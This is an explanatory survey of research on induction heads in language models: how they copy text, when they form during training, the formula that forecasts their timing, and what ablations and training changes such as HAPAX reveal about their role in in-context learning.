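In practice, models are better at copying forwards than backwards. Veitsman and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models saw up to five worked examples and then had to copy a string of 10 to 50 letters and digits. Forward copying was nearly perfect in the base models, and backward copying was worse for every model, prompt and length. The gap remained when the prompts contained only examples and no instructions, so the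 models weren't just confused by words like "backwards".

Further training removed the gap between forward and backward copying. After the researchers trained a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on each direction, using inputs of up to 100 tokens, it copied perfectly both ways on inputs of 101 to 200 tokens. Training on backward copying strengthened the anti-induction heads, which were weaker than the induction heads in the original models. The original gap most likely arose because ordinary text often repeats itself in the same order and rarely in reverse.

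The asymmetry also appears in a practical task. Given a list of changes to a software project, each labelled with a string of random-looking characters, Llama models reproduced the labels in order almost perfectly but made more mistakes when reversing them. The Qwen models couldn't do the task in either direction.

Models' greater difficulty with reversing a string than with copying it is better evidence for the circuit's predictive value than their success on repeated random lists, which is close to the definition of an induction head. If we knew only that a model could copy a string of fifty characters, we might well expect it to be able to reverse the string too, whereas knowing that it copies with induction heads would lead us to expect reversal to be harder.

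### What do chat models do?

Niu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of one of the base models in their study. With a prefix of at least five tokens, both models were nearly perfect. With a one-token prefix, the base model got between 82 and 92 percent right, depending on the gap, while the chat model fell from 63.2 percent with a gap of one token to 30.9 percent with a gap of twenty.

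Training as an assistant seems to have reduced copying only where the evidence of repetition is weak. But this result comes from only one pair of models, and the inputs were bare lists of tokens, not messages in a conversation. There seems to be no published test of what a chat model does when a user sends it a repeated random list with no instructions.

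## Why does the training loss drop suddenly, and can the moment be forecast?

A base model can't copy a repeated list at the start of training. It gains this ability during a short period early in training, when its loss on ordinary text also drops abruptly. The induction circuit explains much of this change, but you couldn't work out the timing from the finished circuit alone, because it depends on the training text and on settings such as how much text the model processes per weight update.

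### What changes during the drop

Olsson and colleagues tested snapshots of 34 transformers saved during training. Twelve of the models were small, with one to six layers, and six were larger, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The rest were small models that were either trained on different text or had an altered form of attention.

Training loss normally falls fast at first and then more and more slowly. In every ordinary model with more than one layer, the fall sped up again once, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, leaving a visible bump in the curve. Most abilities that interest researchers, such as arithmetic, matter for so few tokens that learning them doesn't visibly change the average loss. A bump therefore suggests that the model's predictions changed on a large share of ordinary text.

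The token-loss difference rose in the same window, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and stayed there for the rest of training. The actual next token had been getting at most about 1.16 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, and this rose to about 1.5 times. Induction heads also formed in this window, according to prefix-matching scores from each snapshot. One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and never gained much from a longer context.

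Predictions for individual tokens also suggest copying. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, most of the tokens whose probability changed during the window were repeats. The phrase " The Dursleys" is four tokens long and occurs several times, and the last of the four became much easier to predict. Tokens that broke an earlier pattern became harder to predict.

Still, events that happen together need not cause one another. Nearly all the models read the same text in the same order, so something in the text could have set off the change, although the small models trained only on books changed in the same way. The training schedule could also have played a part. Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change in settings that matched the window. But in their notes on the small models, they place the change earlier, at 1 to 3 billion tokens, and the learning rate (which controls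 how much each step adjusts the weights) was still rising for the first 1.5 billion. The schedule may therefore have affected the timing, but it can't be the whole cause, because the small one-layer models had the same schedule and no bump. For the larger models the timing is only approximate, since each snapshot came after about twice as many steps as the one before.

The most serious alternative explanation is that other circuits form at the same time as induction heads and contribute to the drop in loss. Any circuit in which a later head uses an earlier head's output needs at least two layers, so the absence of a bump in one-layer models isn't evidence for induction heads in particular. Olsson and colleagues considered this a real possibility in large models, which have more heads that could form other circuits.

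### A one-layer model that can copy

To get better evidence, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" used the circuit to predict an experiment's result before running it. If the only reason a one-layer model can't copy is that its keys lack information about the previous token, then supplying that information another way should let the model go through the phase change.

They altered the attention heads so that each key became a blend of two ordinary keys, and called the result a smeared key:

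smeared key at position j = σ(α) × k_j + (1 − σ(α)) × k_(j−1)

Here k_j is the ordinary key at position j, and k_(j−1) is the key one position earlier. Each head has its own trainable number α, which the function σ converts to a value between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is close to 1, the head works like an ordinary one. When it is close to 0, the key at "athan" is almost the same as the ordinary key at "N", so the query from the second "N" can match it. The head can then attend to "athan" without a previous-token head, though the alteration doesn't force it to.

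If induction heads are the main source of learning from context, altered one-layer models should show the phase change, and deeper models might show it earlier than usual. If induction heads are one of several sources, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time.

The results matched the first prediction. The altered one-layer models gained the ability to learn from context, which ordinary one-layer models never gain, and the altered two-layer models gained it sooner than ordinary ones. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) later took up the same idea, examining whether a slight adjustment to attention lets a single layer do what an induction circuit does.

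Barez and colleagues explain that the smeared-key experiment is stronger evidence than switching off a head in a finished model because it changes how easily the head can form and then checks whether the ability follows. Switching off a head shows only that the finished model needs it, not that the ability appeared because the head formed. The one-layer result also counts against the idea that some other multi-layer circuit is responsible, because a one-layer model can't contain one. But smeared keys might help in other ways, such as by letting a head look for a particular pair of adjacent tokens. Olsson and colleagues rated the experiment as weak evidence about large models because it covered only one- and two-layer models.

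The circuit account correctly predicted that the change would occur in a model that normally doesn't show it, and that it would come earlier in another model. It did not predict how many tokens of training either model would need before the change.

### Forecasting the date from two settings

In each training update, a model reads a batch of B texts (the batch size), each C tokens long (the context length), and training then adjusts all its weights once. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, November 2025) showed that these two settings are enough to forecast roughly when induction heads will form.

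They trained models of the GPT-2 type with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters, using batch sizes from 4 to 512 and context lengths from 4 to 2,048. They also included six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they plotted the highest prefix-matching score of any head over the course of training. They then fitted three straight lines to the curve, for the flat start, the steep rise and the levelling off, and took the point where the rise begins as the date of formation. Across the 35 models in which heads formed, the best fit was

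updates ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Each update covers B × C tokens, so multiplying by B × C gives the date in tokens:

tokens ≈ e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000. When the batch size doubles, induction heads form after 23 percent fewer updates but 55 percent more tokens. When the context length doubles, they form after 35 percent fewer updates but 30 percent more tokens. Induction heads therefore do not appear at a fixed number of tokens, which helps explain why earlier studies reported them forming anywhere from 64 million to 3 billion tokens into training. The number of parameters had no detectable effect.

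For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, B^0.37 is about 2.8 and C^0.62 is about 73.5, so the forecast is 574,000 / (2.8 × 73.5), or about 2,800 updates. At 16,384 tokens per update, that makes 46 million tokens. For the Pythia models, which used a batch size of 1,024 and a context length of 2,048, the forecast is about 390 updates, but each update covers 2.1 million tokens, so the total is about 0.8 billion tokens.

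Aoyama and colleagues ran six combinations of settings three times each, with different random starting weights. Each observed figure below is the average of three runs, and the forecasts come from the formula.

| Batch size | Context length | Forecast updates | Observed updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
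| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

In the first worked case, the heads formed at about 53 million tokens instead of the forecast 46 million. Five of the six forecasts are within about a third of the observed figure. The worst forecast is for a batch size of 16 and a context length of 2,048, where the heads formed almost 60 percent later than forecast. Chance can't explain that error, because the three runs with those settings differed by only a few percent. The benefit of larger batches and longer contexts seems to level off. Increasing the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens should have saved 35 percent of the updates but saved only about 11 percent, and increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 should have saved 40 percent but saved about 16 percent.

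The formula's constants come partly from the same settings as these runs, so the runs are not an independent test. Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between forecast and observed dates, measured in tokens. This makes the formula look more accurate than it is, because both dates contain the factor B × C, which varies enormously between models. In a stricter check, they fitted the formula to 28 of the models and forecast the number of updates for the other seven. They did this five times with different groups of seven, and the formula accounted for 77 to 93 percent of the variation, which is still very good for a formula with two inputs.

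Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, retrained the four smallest Pythia models because the public snapshots are too far apart to show a rapid change. In the model with 160 million parameters, the main induction head had a prefix-matching score of 0.4 to 0.5 by about update 800, which is compatible with a rise that began near update 390. In the model with 14 million parameters, the score only started to rise at about update 1,000 and reached that level at about update 2,000. The models with 31 and 70 million parameters fell in between. Very small models therefore seem to form induction heads later, even though size made no difference among the models used for the formula, which all had 50 million parameters or more.

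The formula does worse on the small models that Olsson and colleagues trained. Each update used about a million tokens in texts of 8,192 tokens, which implies a batch size of about 128. For these values, the formula predicts that induction heads will form after roughly 375 million tokens, but they formed no earlier than 1 billion. One likely reason is that 8,192 tokens is four times the longest context used to fit the formula. Another is that the formula has no term for the learning rate, which was still rising at 375 million tokens in these models but peaked after 10 million in the GPT-2 runs. The formula is best used for models trained in much the same way as those used to fit it.

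A model whose induction heads form earlier isn't necessarily better. With the context length fixed at 1,024 and the training text at a billion tokens, larger batches made the heads form after fewer updates, but the final loss improved up to a batch size of 64 and then got worse.

### How much repetition the text must contain

Induction heads will not form at any batch size if copying never helps to predict the training text. Aoyama and colleagues used two quantities to measure how much copying helps. Frequency is the share of tokens that occurred earlier in the same text. Reliability is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before.

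In the list "copper ladder seven moss glass river copper ladder glass river", the last four words are repeats, so the frequency is 4/10. The second "copper" is again followed by "ladder", and the second "glass" by "river". The second "ladder" is followed by a different word this time, and the second "river" has nothing after it, so neither counts and the reliability is 2/4.

They trained 60 two-layer models on artificial text, each with a different combination of frequency and reliability. Strong induction heads formed only above a boundary, which they describe with the formula

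reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

The formula requires a reliability of about 0.20 if half the tokens are repeats, 0.37 if a tenth are, and 0.89 if only one in a hundred is. Reliability matters more than frequency. At a reliability of 0.1, no heads formed however common the repeats were, but once reliability reached 0.3, a frequency of 0.1 was enough. We should expect this if training builds the circuit because it lowers the loss, since a head that copies at a reliability of 0.1 promotes the wrong token nine times out of ten.

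The exact boundary doesn't carry over to natural text. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used for their main experiments, a stretch of 64 tokens has an average frequency of about 0.17 and a reliability of about 0.07. This combination is far below the boundary, yet models trained on stretches of that length formed induction heads. This is probably because the artificial text applied the same repetition rates to every token, while repetition in natural text is very uneven. A head can learn from the reliable cases, such as full names, even when the average is low.

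Experiments on natural text also found that repetition helps induction heads form. With batch size and context length fixed, training on stretches of text with more repeated word pairs made the heads stronger and their scores rise faster, but the rise didn't begin significantly earlier. No heads formed when only 30 percent of the stretches contained a repeated pair. None formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer either, and over 95 percent of stretches that short contain no repeated pair.

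Repetition alone may not be enough for induction heads to form. In artificial text where the underlying word statistics made each token independent of the one before, no head had a high prefix-matching score, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. Other measures did show some copying in these models, and Aoyama and colleagues could not explain why the measures disagreed. Close to the boundary, induction heads formed only if the text, like natural language, also had a few very common words, many rare ones, and words that fall into categories.

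### Which texts produce the heads?

A sudden change might suggest that the model came across some especially instructive text just beforehand. Chen and colleagues tested this with influence functions, a statistical method that estimates how a trained model would change if one training text counted slightly more. For an attention head,

influence of text z = −(gradient of the head's copying score)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on z)

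A gradient lists how much a quantity changes when each weight changes slightly. H is a matrix describing how sharply the loss curves in different directions. It is used to convert the gradient for z into the change in weights that extra emphasis on z would cause. The influence is positive if this change strengthens the head's copying. Computing H exactly is impractical, so Chen and colleagues approximated it and considered only that head's weights.

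Researchers calculated the influence of every text the models trained on while their induction heads were forming, about 800,000 to 1.2 million texts per model. The most influential texts were highly repetitive: XML files, LaTeX documents, program code, database records and meaningless strings that repeat the same few characters. The top 10% of texts accounted for up to half of the total influence.

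The team checked these estimates by retraining the models. Leaving out the most influential texts, at most a tenth of the total, delayed or weakened the induction heads, while repeating those texts made the heads develop faster. Doing the same with an equal number of random texts had little effect. The speedup from repeating influential texts fits the finding that extra repetition makes the scores rise faster. In both cases, the heads eventually reached about the same strength as in an ordinary run.

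In these experiments, the token-loss difference improved when the induction heads developed faster and worsened when they were held back. This supports a causal link between the two, though repetitive text could also teach a model other things that help it use context.

No special text set off the change. Influential texts turned up at an even rate throughout the period studied, with no cluster just before the heads appeared. In the 14-million-parameter model, Chen and colleagues replaced the influential texts from updates 1,400 to 1,500 with influential texts from earlier or later in training. These substitutes also worked better than random ones. The heads continued to develop even when the model learned from only a random 5 percent of the texts in that window.

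Chen and colleagues conclude that the evidence for copying accumulates steadily until the heads form. Repetitive texts contain more of this evidence, so the heads form sooner. The team also had a language model write programs that generate artificial repetitive text, based on patterns in the examples that most influenced the smallest model. Adding this text raised induction scores by about 10 to 16 percent in all four models by the end of the period.

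### How steady learning leads to a sudden drop

The simplified transformer of Muşat and colleagues offers a possible explanation for why the ability doesn't grow steadily even if the evidence arrives steadily. In that model, only three of 19 numbers end up accounting for the ability. One controls the first layer's attention, one the second layer's and one the output layer, and none of them is much use without the others.

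Muşat and colleagues prove that the three numbers grow in the reverse of the order in which the finished circuit uses them. Suppose the input contains N item-label pairs. At the start of training, attention is spread evenly over the input, so the second layer passes on an average of all the items and labels. That average includes the right label, so the output layer can lower the loss a little by producing that label. The gradient that increases the output number is proportional to 1/N, so the number becomes large after a time proportional to N.

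Once the output layer is in place, the second layer can reduce the loss by attending to the right label. Even untrained, the first layer gives each label a faint record of the item before it, which is enough for the second layer to start matching. But because the record is faint, the gradient is proportional only to 1/N², so this step takes time proportional to N², and the loss hardly changes during it. The first layer learns last, when the other two parts are already working. Any sharpening of the record then immediately improves the answers, so the first layer's parameter grows quickly and the loss falls abruptly as the parts start to work together.

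Muşat and colleagues also trained the model with the other 16 numbers fixed at zero. The remaining three developed in almost the same way, but slightly faster. In this model, then, the drop in loss comes entirely from an induction circuit forming. The proofs assume conditions that real training doesn't meet, such as weights that start at exactly zero and updates based on all possible inputs at once.

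One result appears to contradict the forecasting formula. In the simplified model, doubling the number of pairs makes the circuit take four times as long to form, while in models trained on natural text, a longer context reduces the number of updates needed to form it. The simplified model has to retrieve a single label, so each additional pair is only a distraction, whereas a longer context in natural text also gives the model more tokens per update and more repeated phrases to learn from. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that these advantages level off for long contexts while the distraction keeps growing. This might be why a context of 2,048 tokens helped so much less than the formula predicted, but they describe it as only a plausible account.

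### Why the finished circuit gives no date

The forecasting formula uses the batch size, the context length and a constant fitted to earlier training runs, none of which appears in a description of how an induction head works. The head formed at 53 million tokens with batches of 16 texts and at about 430 million with batches of 512, but it copies "athan" after "N" in the same way in both cases. Muşat and colleagues could derive the timing because they knew the starting weights, the task and the learning rule as well as the circuit.

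The circuit in a finished model may not consist of the heads that caused the original drop. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tested every attention head at many points during the training of models with about a billion parameters. It compared each head's attention to the correct earlier token with the amount that token would get if attention were spread evenly over all positions. In OLMoE, the two strongest heads when the circuit formed were at 165 and 156 times this baseline, but by the end of training one had fallen to 3 times the baseline and the other to the baseline itself. In a Pythia model, one of the two leading heads fell from 164 times the baseline to about 50 times, the minimum to count as an induction head.

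A model can also build the circuit in several ways. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trained a three-layer model from 12 random starting points on artificial sequences with their own word-pair statistics, and tracked which of three competing induction circuits became dominant. To find out how a model first learned to copy, researchers need snapshots from when it was learning. In OLMoE, tracing back from the finished induction heads would miss the two that were strongest when the ability appeared.

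## What is lost when the heads are removed or never form?

Induction heads form just as models learn to copy, but this timing doesn't establish how much a finished model depends on them. Researchers have tested this by switching heads off in a trained model and by changing the training objective so that the heads form more weakly or more strongly than usual. Based on how the circuit works, a model with few working induction heads should be bad at repeating random lists. The other effects are harder to predict. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. If so, the damage should be widespread.

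### Switching heads off in small models

Researchers usually switch a head off by replacing its output with zeros (zero ablation) or with its average output over many texts (mean ablation). Zeros can disrupt later layers just because those layers rarely received such input in training, a side effect that mean ablation reduces.

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. In small models, switching off the induction heads greatly reduced the token-loss difference. They considered this strong evidence that the heads cause most of that difference in small models without MLPs, and medium evidence in small models with MLPs. For large models, they had only correlational evidence.

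*Reading Without a Reader* describes a 2026 test that removed only the top-scoring induction head from each of eight small open models and compared the damage to copying with that from removing each of 24 random heads. In OPT-125M, Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M, removing the induction head hurt copying more than removing any of the 24 random heads. In the GPT-2 family, the effect was weak or not statistically significant.

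In the same test, removing the MLP from the head's layer hurt copying about as much as removing the head, or more. In Pythia 70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. We therefore can't infer from the head's ablation that attention matters more than MLPs for copying. Nor can we infer that the MLP does the copying, because an MLP is much larger than a single head and removing it may damage nearly everything the model does.

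Removing the top induction head from Pythia 160M hardly changed how much better the model predicts real words than impossible strings of letters. The gap was 4.36 bits per byte without the head and 4.32 with it.

Removing a single head may also understate how much a model relies on induction, because other heads can do the same job. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used model weights to estimate which components can pass information to which others, and grouped the attention heads into closely connected communities. In a GPT-2 model, one community contained all five of the model's induction heads, and removing the whole community reduced in-context copying by 94.7 percent. The community also included other heads, so the loss may not be due to the induction heads alone.

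Wang also found that induction depends on a surprisingly small part of a model's internal representation. GPT-2 small represents each position in a text as a list of 768 numbers, which we can picture as a point in a 768-dimensional space. In six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, deleting two dimensions of such a space, chosen using the model's weights, destroyed 82 to 96 percent of induction ability.

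### Copying by meaning

Large models seem to have a second way to copy, which works with whole words and their meanings. They may therefore still be able to repeat a sentence when their induction heads no longer work, although the minimal circuit's account implies that they should fail.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads of both kinds in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave each model a random list twice, and after the first copy they put a name or word of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which might be split into "w", "ax" and "wing". They then made an altered text by replacing the first copy and the word with unrelated tokens, so that the model had nothing to copy. They inserted one head's output from the intact text into the altered one and measured which tokens became more probable.

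Feucht and colleagues chose the last position before the word was due to start again. An ordinary induction head should promote the word's first token, "w", there. A head that also promotes the second token, "ax", which is not due until one step later, probably carries information about the whole word. The researchers call heads with a strong effect of this kind concept induction heads, and ordinary ones token induction heads. To find token induction heads, they used random tokens instead of a word and measured the effect on the next token. The two sets of heads hardly overlapped.

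Token heads attend to the next token to be copied, while concept heads attend to the last token of the next word, where models tend to store information about the whole word.

To find out what each kind of head does, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words followed by the start of a matching list. Depending on the task, the second list contained translations, synonyms, antonyms, the same words in capitals, or exact copies. In another task, the models had to copy random tokens exactly. The researchers then mean-ablated the heads with the highest scores.

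In Llama-2-7B, removing token heads ruined the copying of random tokens but left translation, synonyms and antonyms intact. Removing concept heads had roughly the opposite effect. The model could still copy English words after either removal, presumably because it can use either type of head to do so. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but removing token heads gave less clear results in Pythia 6.9B.

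The researchers removed the top 32 token heads from Llama-2-7B, about 3 percent of its heads, and had it copy a sentence from Vladimir Nabokov's *Pale Fire* that starts "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines". The model wrote "I have reread my comments on his lines" and rearranged the rest of the sentence while keeping most of its meaning. When Llama-3-8B had to copy a short Python program, also with 32 token heads removed, it replaced a loop with a more compact, equivalent expression.

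Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain injury. One patient read "canary" as "parrot", which suggests he could still understand something of a word's meaning without being able to read its letters.

These examples show that paraphrasing can happen, but not how often. The team chose to remove 32 heads because this produced paraphrases without stopping the copying altogether. The ablations on word lists are better evidence, as they cover 1,024 inputs per task.

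We can therefore infer more from the presence of token induction heads than from their absence. We can expect a model with these heads to copy a random list and a model without them to fail, but the model without them might still copy ordinary sentences, perhaps with some changes in wording.

### Function vector heads

Copying can't explain success on abstractive tasks. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite".

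They find these heads by first spoiling the examples. Take the input "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", to which the right answer is "late". Shuffling the answers gives "hot: short, tall: cold, early:", which no longer shows a clear task. The researchers then replace one head's output with its average output on unspoiled examples of the same task. The head's score is

function vector score = (probability of "late" with the replacement) − (probability of "late" without it)

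A high score means that the head's output alone gives the rest of the model some information about which task to do. In most of the models, inserting the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs restored most of the accuracy lost by shuffling.

Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In their first test, removing either induction heads or function vector heads lowered accuracy on tasks learned from ten examples, and removing function vector heads lowered it more. But a head's induction score is correlated with its function vector score. A typical function vector head has a higher induction score than 90 to 95 percent of all heads, and some heads rank near the top on both, so removing the top induction heads also removes some function vector heads.

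To separate the effects of the two kinds of head, the researchers repeated the test but kept any induction head that was also in the top 2 percent for function vectors. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the other induction heads lowered accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the best induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The two removals had similar effects in the 70-million-parameter model, and the difference between them grew with model size.

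The token-loss difference, by contrast, depended more on induction heads than on function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as model size increased. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind had no more effect than removing random heads. This fits poorly with the strong effects that Olsson and colleagues found in small models. The two teams studied different models, and only Yin and Steinhardt kept the heads that ranked highly on both scores, so their results aren't directly comparable.

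*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on three newer models based on a design with 3 billion parameters. The researchers trained all three on the same 100 billion tokens, in the same order. The first was an ordinary model with 36 layers. The second started with four layers and grew to 36 as they repeatedly duplicated some of its layers. The third had 28 layers but ran eight of them twice.

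In all three models, removing function vector heads damaged learning from examples more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads did more damage to the token-loss difference. But removing larger shares of the induction heads damaged both more in the second and third models than in the ordinary one. How a model gets its depth therefore affects how much it relies on induction heads. In the second model, 10 of the 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers.

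Kapl and colleagues also measured the damage at each position in texts of 4,096 tokens after removing 9 percent of the heads. The damage from removing function vector heads soon levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position. In the ordinary model, however, removing function vector heads still did more harm than removing induction heads late in the text.

The token-loss difference picks out heads whose usefulness grows along the text, but it can't show which heads contribute most to predicting the later tokens. If removing a head raises the loss by 0.3 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token, the difference stays the same, even though the head is important at both positions.

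### Do function vector heads start out as induction heads?

In the Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt followed through training, induction heads appeared around update 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around update 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function vector scores first had high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction.

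Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction might be a stepping stone to function vectors. A model would first learn induction, which is simpler, then convert some of its induction heads to the more useful function vector method. Alternatively, function vector heads might do both jobs, which would lower their induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because removing function vector heads with low induction scores still hurts the model's performance a lot.

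If induction is a necessary step toward learning tasks from examples, a model that never develops strong induction heads should have trouble learning that way. Testing this requires changing the training, because ablating heads in a finished model can't undo any contribution they made earlier in training.

### Training a model without rewarding copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, developed a training method called HAPAX. The name comes from *hapax legomenon*, the linguistic term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads ordinary text, but the loss leaves out every token that an induction head could have predicted. Formally, it leaves out the token at position j if the same pair of tokens has occurred before:

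(token i − 1, token i) = (token j − 1, token j) for some earlier position i

In the list "copper ladder seven moss glass river copper ladder glass river", the second "copper" and the second "glass" count, because the pairs "river copper" and "ladder glass" have not occurred before. The second "ladder" and the second "river" don't count, because they follow "copper" and "glass", as they did the first time.

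This removes the reward for copying and also trains the model against it. Suppose "copper" comes up again after an earlier "copper ladder". The next token is excluded from the loss if it is "ladder" and counted if it is anything else. A literal copy is therefore wrong at every position that counts, and a model that promotes "ladder" there gets a higher loss.

Şahin and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters each, one normally and one with HAPAX, on the same 41.7 billion tokens. HAPAX left 31.7 percent of these tokens out of the loss, which shows how often an induction head can make a prediction in ordinary text.

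After 5,000 updates, the ordinary model got 93.7 percent right when completing repeated random lists of 25 tokens, while the HAPAX model got 13.3 percent. A smaller amount of training signal can't explain the gap, because a third model, whose loss left out the same number of tokens chosen at random, got 93.5 percent. When training ended at 19,900 updates, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66 percent lower than the ordinary model's, so HAPAX greatly weakened copying but didn't eliminate it.

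The HAPAX model also never had the sudden drop in loss that normally comes with induction heads. After 5,000 updates, its loss on held-out text was 3.76 nats, against 2.67 for the ordinary model and 2.70 for the model with random omissions. On average, it gave the actual next token about a third as much probability as the ordinary model did.

In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training. Only one head in the HAPAX model did, and its score rose gradually over about 1,800 updates. Even when HAPAX heads attended to the right token, they often didn't copy it. Six of the ten with the highest prefix-matching scores made the correct token less probable, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model.

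Some matching survived, perhaps because training still produces previous-token heads, which are useful for other things, such as joining word fragments. Inserting the output of an early layer that contained such heads into a model with random, untrained weights raised the highest prefix-matching score among its later heads from 0.076 to 0.122. Some heads may therefore start out with a slight tendency to match because of their random weights.

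### What the HAPAX model could still learn

Şahin and colleagues tested both models on 34 abstractive tasks, such as giving a country's capital or the past tense of a verb, with five examples each. They also ran a version that kept the right answer out of the examples, which matters for tasks with few possible answers, where a model can score well by copying one from the examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, including for two tasks where the models differed in informative ways. All figures except those in the first row are from the end of training.

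| Test | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeating random lists (5,000 updates) | 93.7 | 13.3 |
| Choosing the first of five words | 95.6 | 17.1 |
| 34 abstractive tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| The same tasks, answer kept out of the examples | 15.1 | 22.1 |
| Judging sentiment | 64.6 | 17.4 |
| Judging sentiment, answer kept out of the examples | 2.7 | 36.8 |

The HAPAX model did much worse than the ordinary model on tasks that require copying from the input, such as choosing the first of five words, but about as well on the abstractive tasks. When the answer was missing from the examples, both models learned the abstractive tasks at about the same time in training. More examples helped on most tasks, so the models didn't rely only on what they had already learned.

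The HAPAX model's lead when the answer was kept out of the examples doesn't show that it is better at learning tasks. The sentiment task has only a few possible labels, and if the examples never show the right one, every label a model could copy from them is wrong. The ordinary model tends to copy one anyway, while HAPAX training discourages this. Copying less hurts the HAPAX model when the right label does appear in the examples, which probably explains its low score on the normal version of the task.

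The four language tasks, which include plurals and past tenses, give a fairer comparison because keeping the answer out made almost no difference to the scores. On these tasks, the HAPAX model averaged 39.8 percent and the ordinary model 30.3 percent, so learning from examples doesn't require strong induction heads in a model of this size. Function vector heads also formed in the HAPAX model, and its performance on abstractive tasks depended on them. This counts against the idea that a model must develop many strong induction heads before function vector heads can form. It doesn't rule out a smaller role for the weak matching that remained.

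A stricter version of HAPAX did worse on the abstractive tasks. It also left out tokens that could be predicted by copying from a similar pair, such as when two tokens differ only in a space before the word. This removed 52.5 percent of the tokens from the loss. The resulting model averaged 10.9 percent on the abstractive tasks, or 12.8 percent when the answer was kept out of the examples. Looser matching may help with such tasks, but the low scores could also come from the stricter rule removing much more of the training signal. No model with 52.5 percent of tokens left out at random was available for comparison.

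The token-loss difference rose suddenly in the ordinary model but got worse during training in the HAPAX model. Şahin and colleagues then recalculated it using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The sudden rise in the ordinary model disappeared, and the two models no longer differed significantly. The rise therefore reflects copying and has little to do with the ability to learn abstractive tasks.

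The main comparison used one training run for each method. Two more pairs of runs, on different hardware and at different numerical precision, showed similar trends, as did a comparison of models with 2.8 billion parameters. The run with random omissions lasted only 5,000 updates. All the models were small by current standards and got most abstractive answers wrong, so the results may not hold for models that can do much harder tasks.

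### Adding repeated lists to the training text

If induction heads were what limits learning from examples, giving a model more practice at copying should help. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this with a method called Bi-Induct, which inserts short artificial texts between the natural ones. Each artificial text consisted of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. At the start of training, one came before about half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero. Other versions reversed the second copy or mixed the two directions.

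Sabry and Belz trained models with 130 million, 500 million and a billion parameters, and kept the amount of computation the same for each size. At the two smaller sizes, the artificial texts made induction heads appear two or three layers earlier, and slightly more heads showed copying behaviour. Sabry and Belz describe the increase in induction activity as reliable, but it did not hold at a billion parameters. At that size, the model trained only on natural text had 12 heads with positive copying scores, compared with six in the model trained with forward copies, and had stronger induction heads in its earlier layers.

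Performance on standard tests hardly changed. At 500 million parameters, the average score over 14 tests was 23.9 percent with forward copies and 23.6 percent without. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing one from a list, the methods performed about equally at the smaller sizes, but at a billion parameters the model trained only on natural text did clearly better.

Training on the artificial texts also made the models worse at predicting natural text. With forward copies, the loss on natural text was about 0.17 nats higher in the smallest model and 0.06 nats higher in the largest. Part of this increase may be because the models had less natural text to learn from.

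Reversed copies did almost nothing to produce heads that copy backwards. The highest score was about 0.04 out of a possible 1.

Sabry and Belz then removed the strongest induction heads from each layer. The table shows the change in average score on the 19 simpler tasks, as a percentage of the undamaged model's score.

| Parameters | Natural text only: induction heads removed | Natural text only: random heads removed | Forward copies added: induction heads removed | Forward copies added: random heads removed |
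| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 130 million | −22.6 | +17.0 | −4.9 | +7.3 |
| 500 million | −14.6 | −4.2 | −10.3 | +3.8 |
| 1 billion | −19.5 | −4.0 | −14.5 | −2.6 |

Models trained only on natural text lost more when their induction heads were removed than models also trained on copying. Training on copying may have created spare heads that could take over, instead of making the model depend more on induction. However, the figures are noisy. Removing random heads from the smallest natural-text model improved its score by 17 percent.

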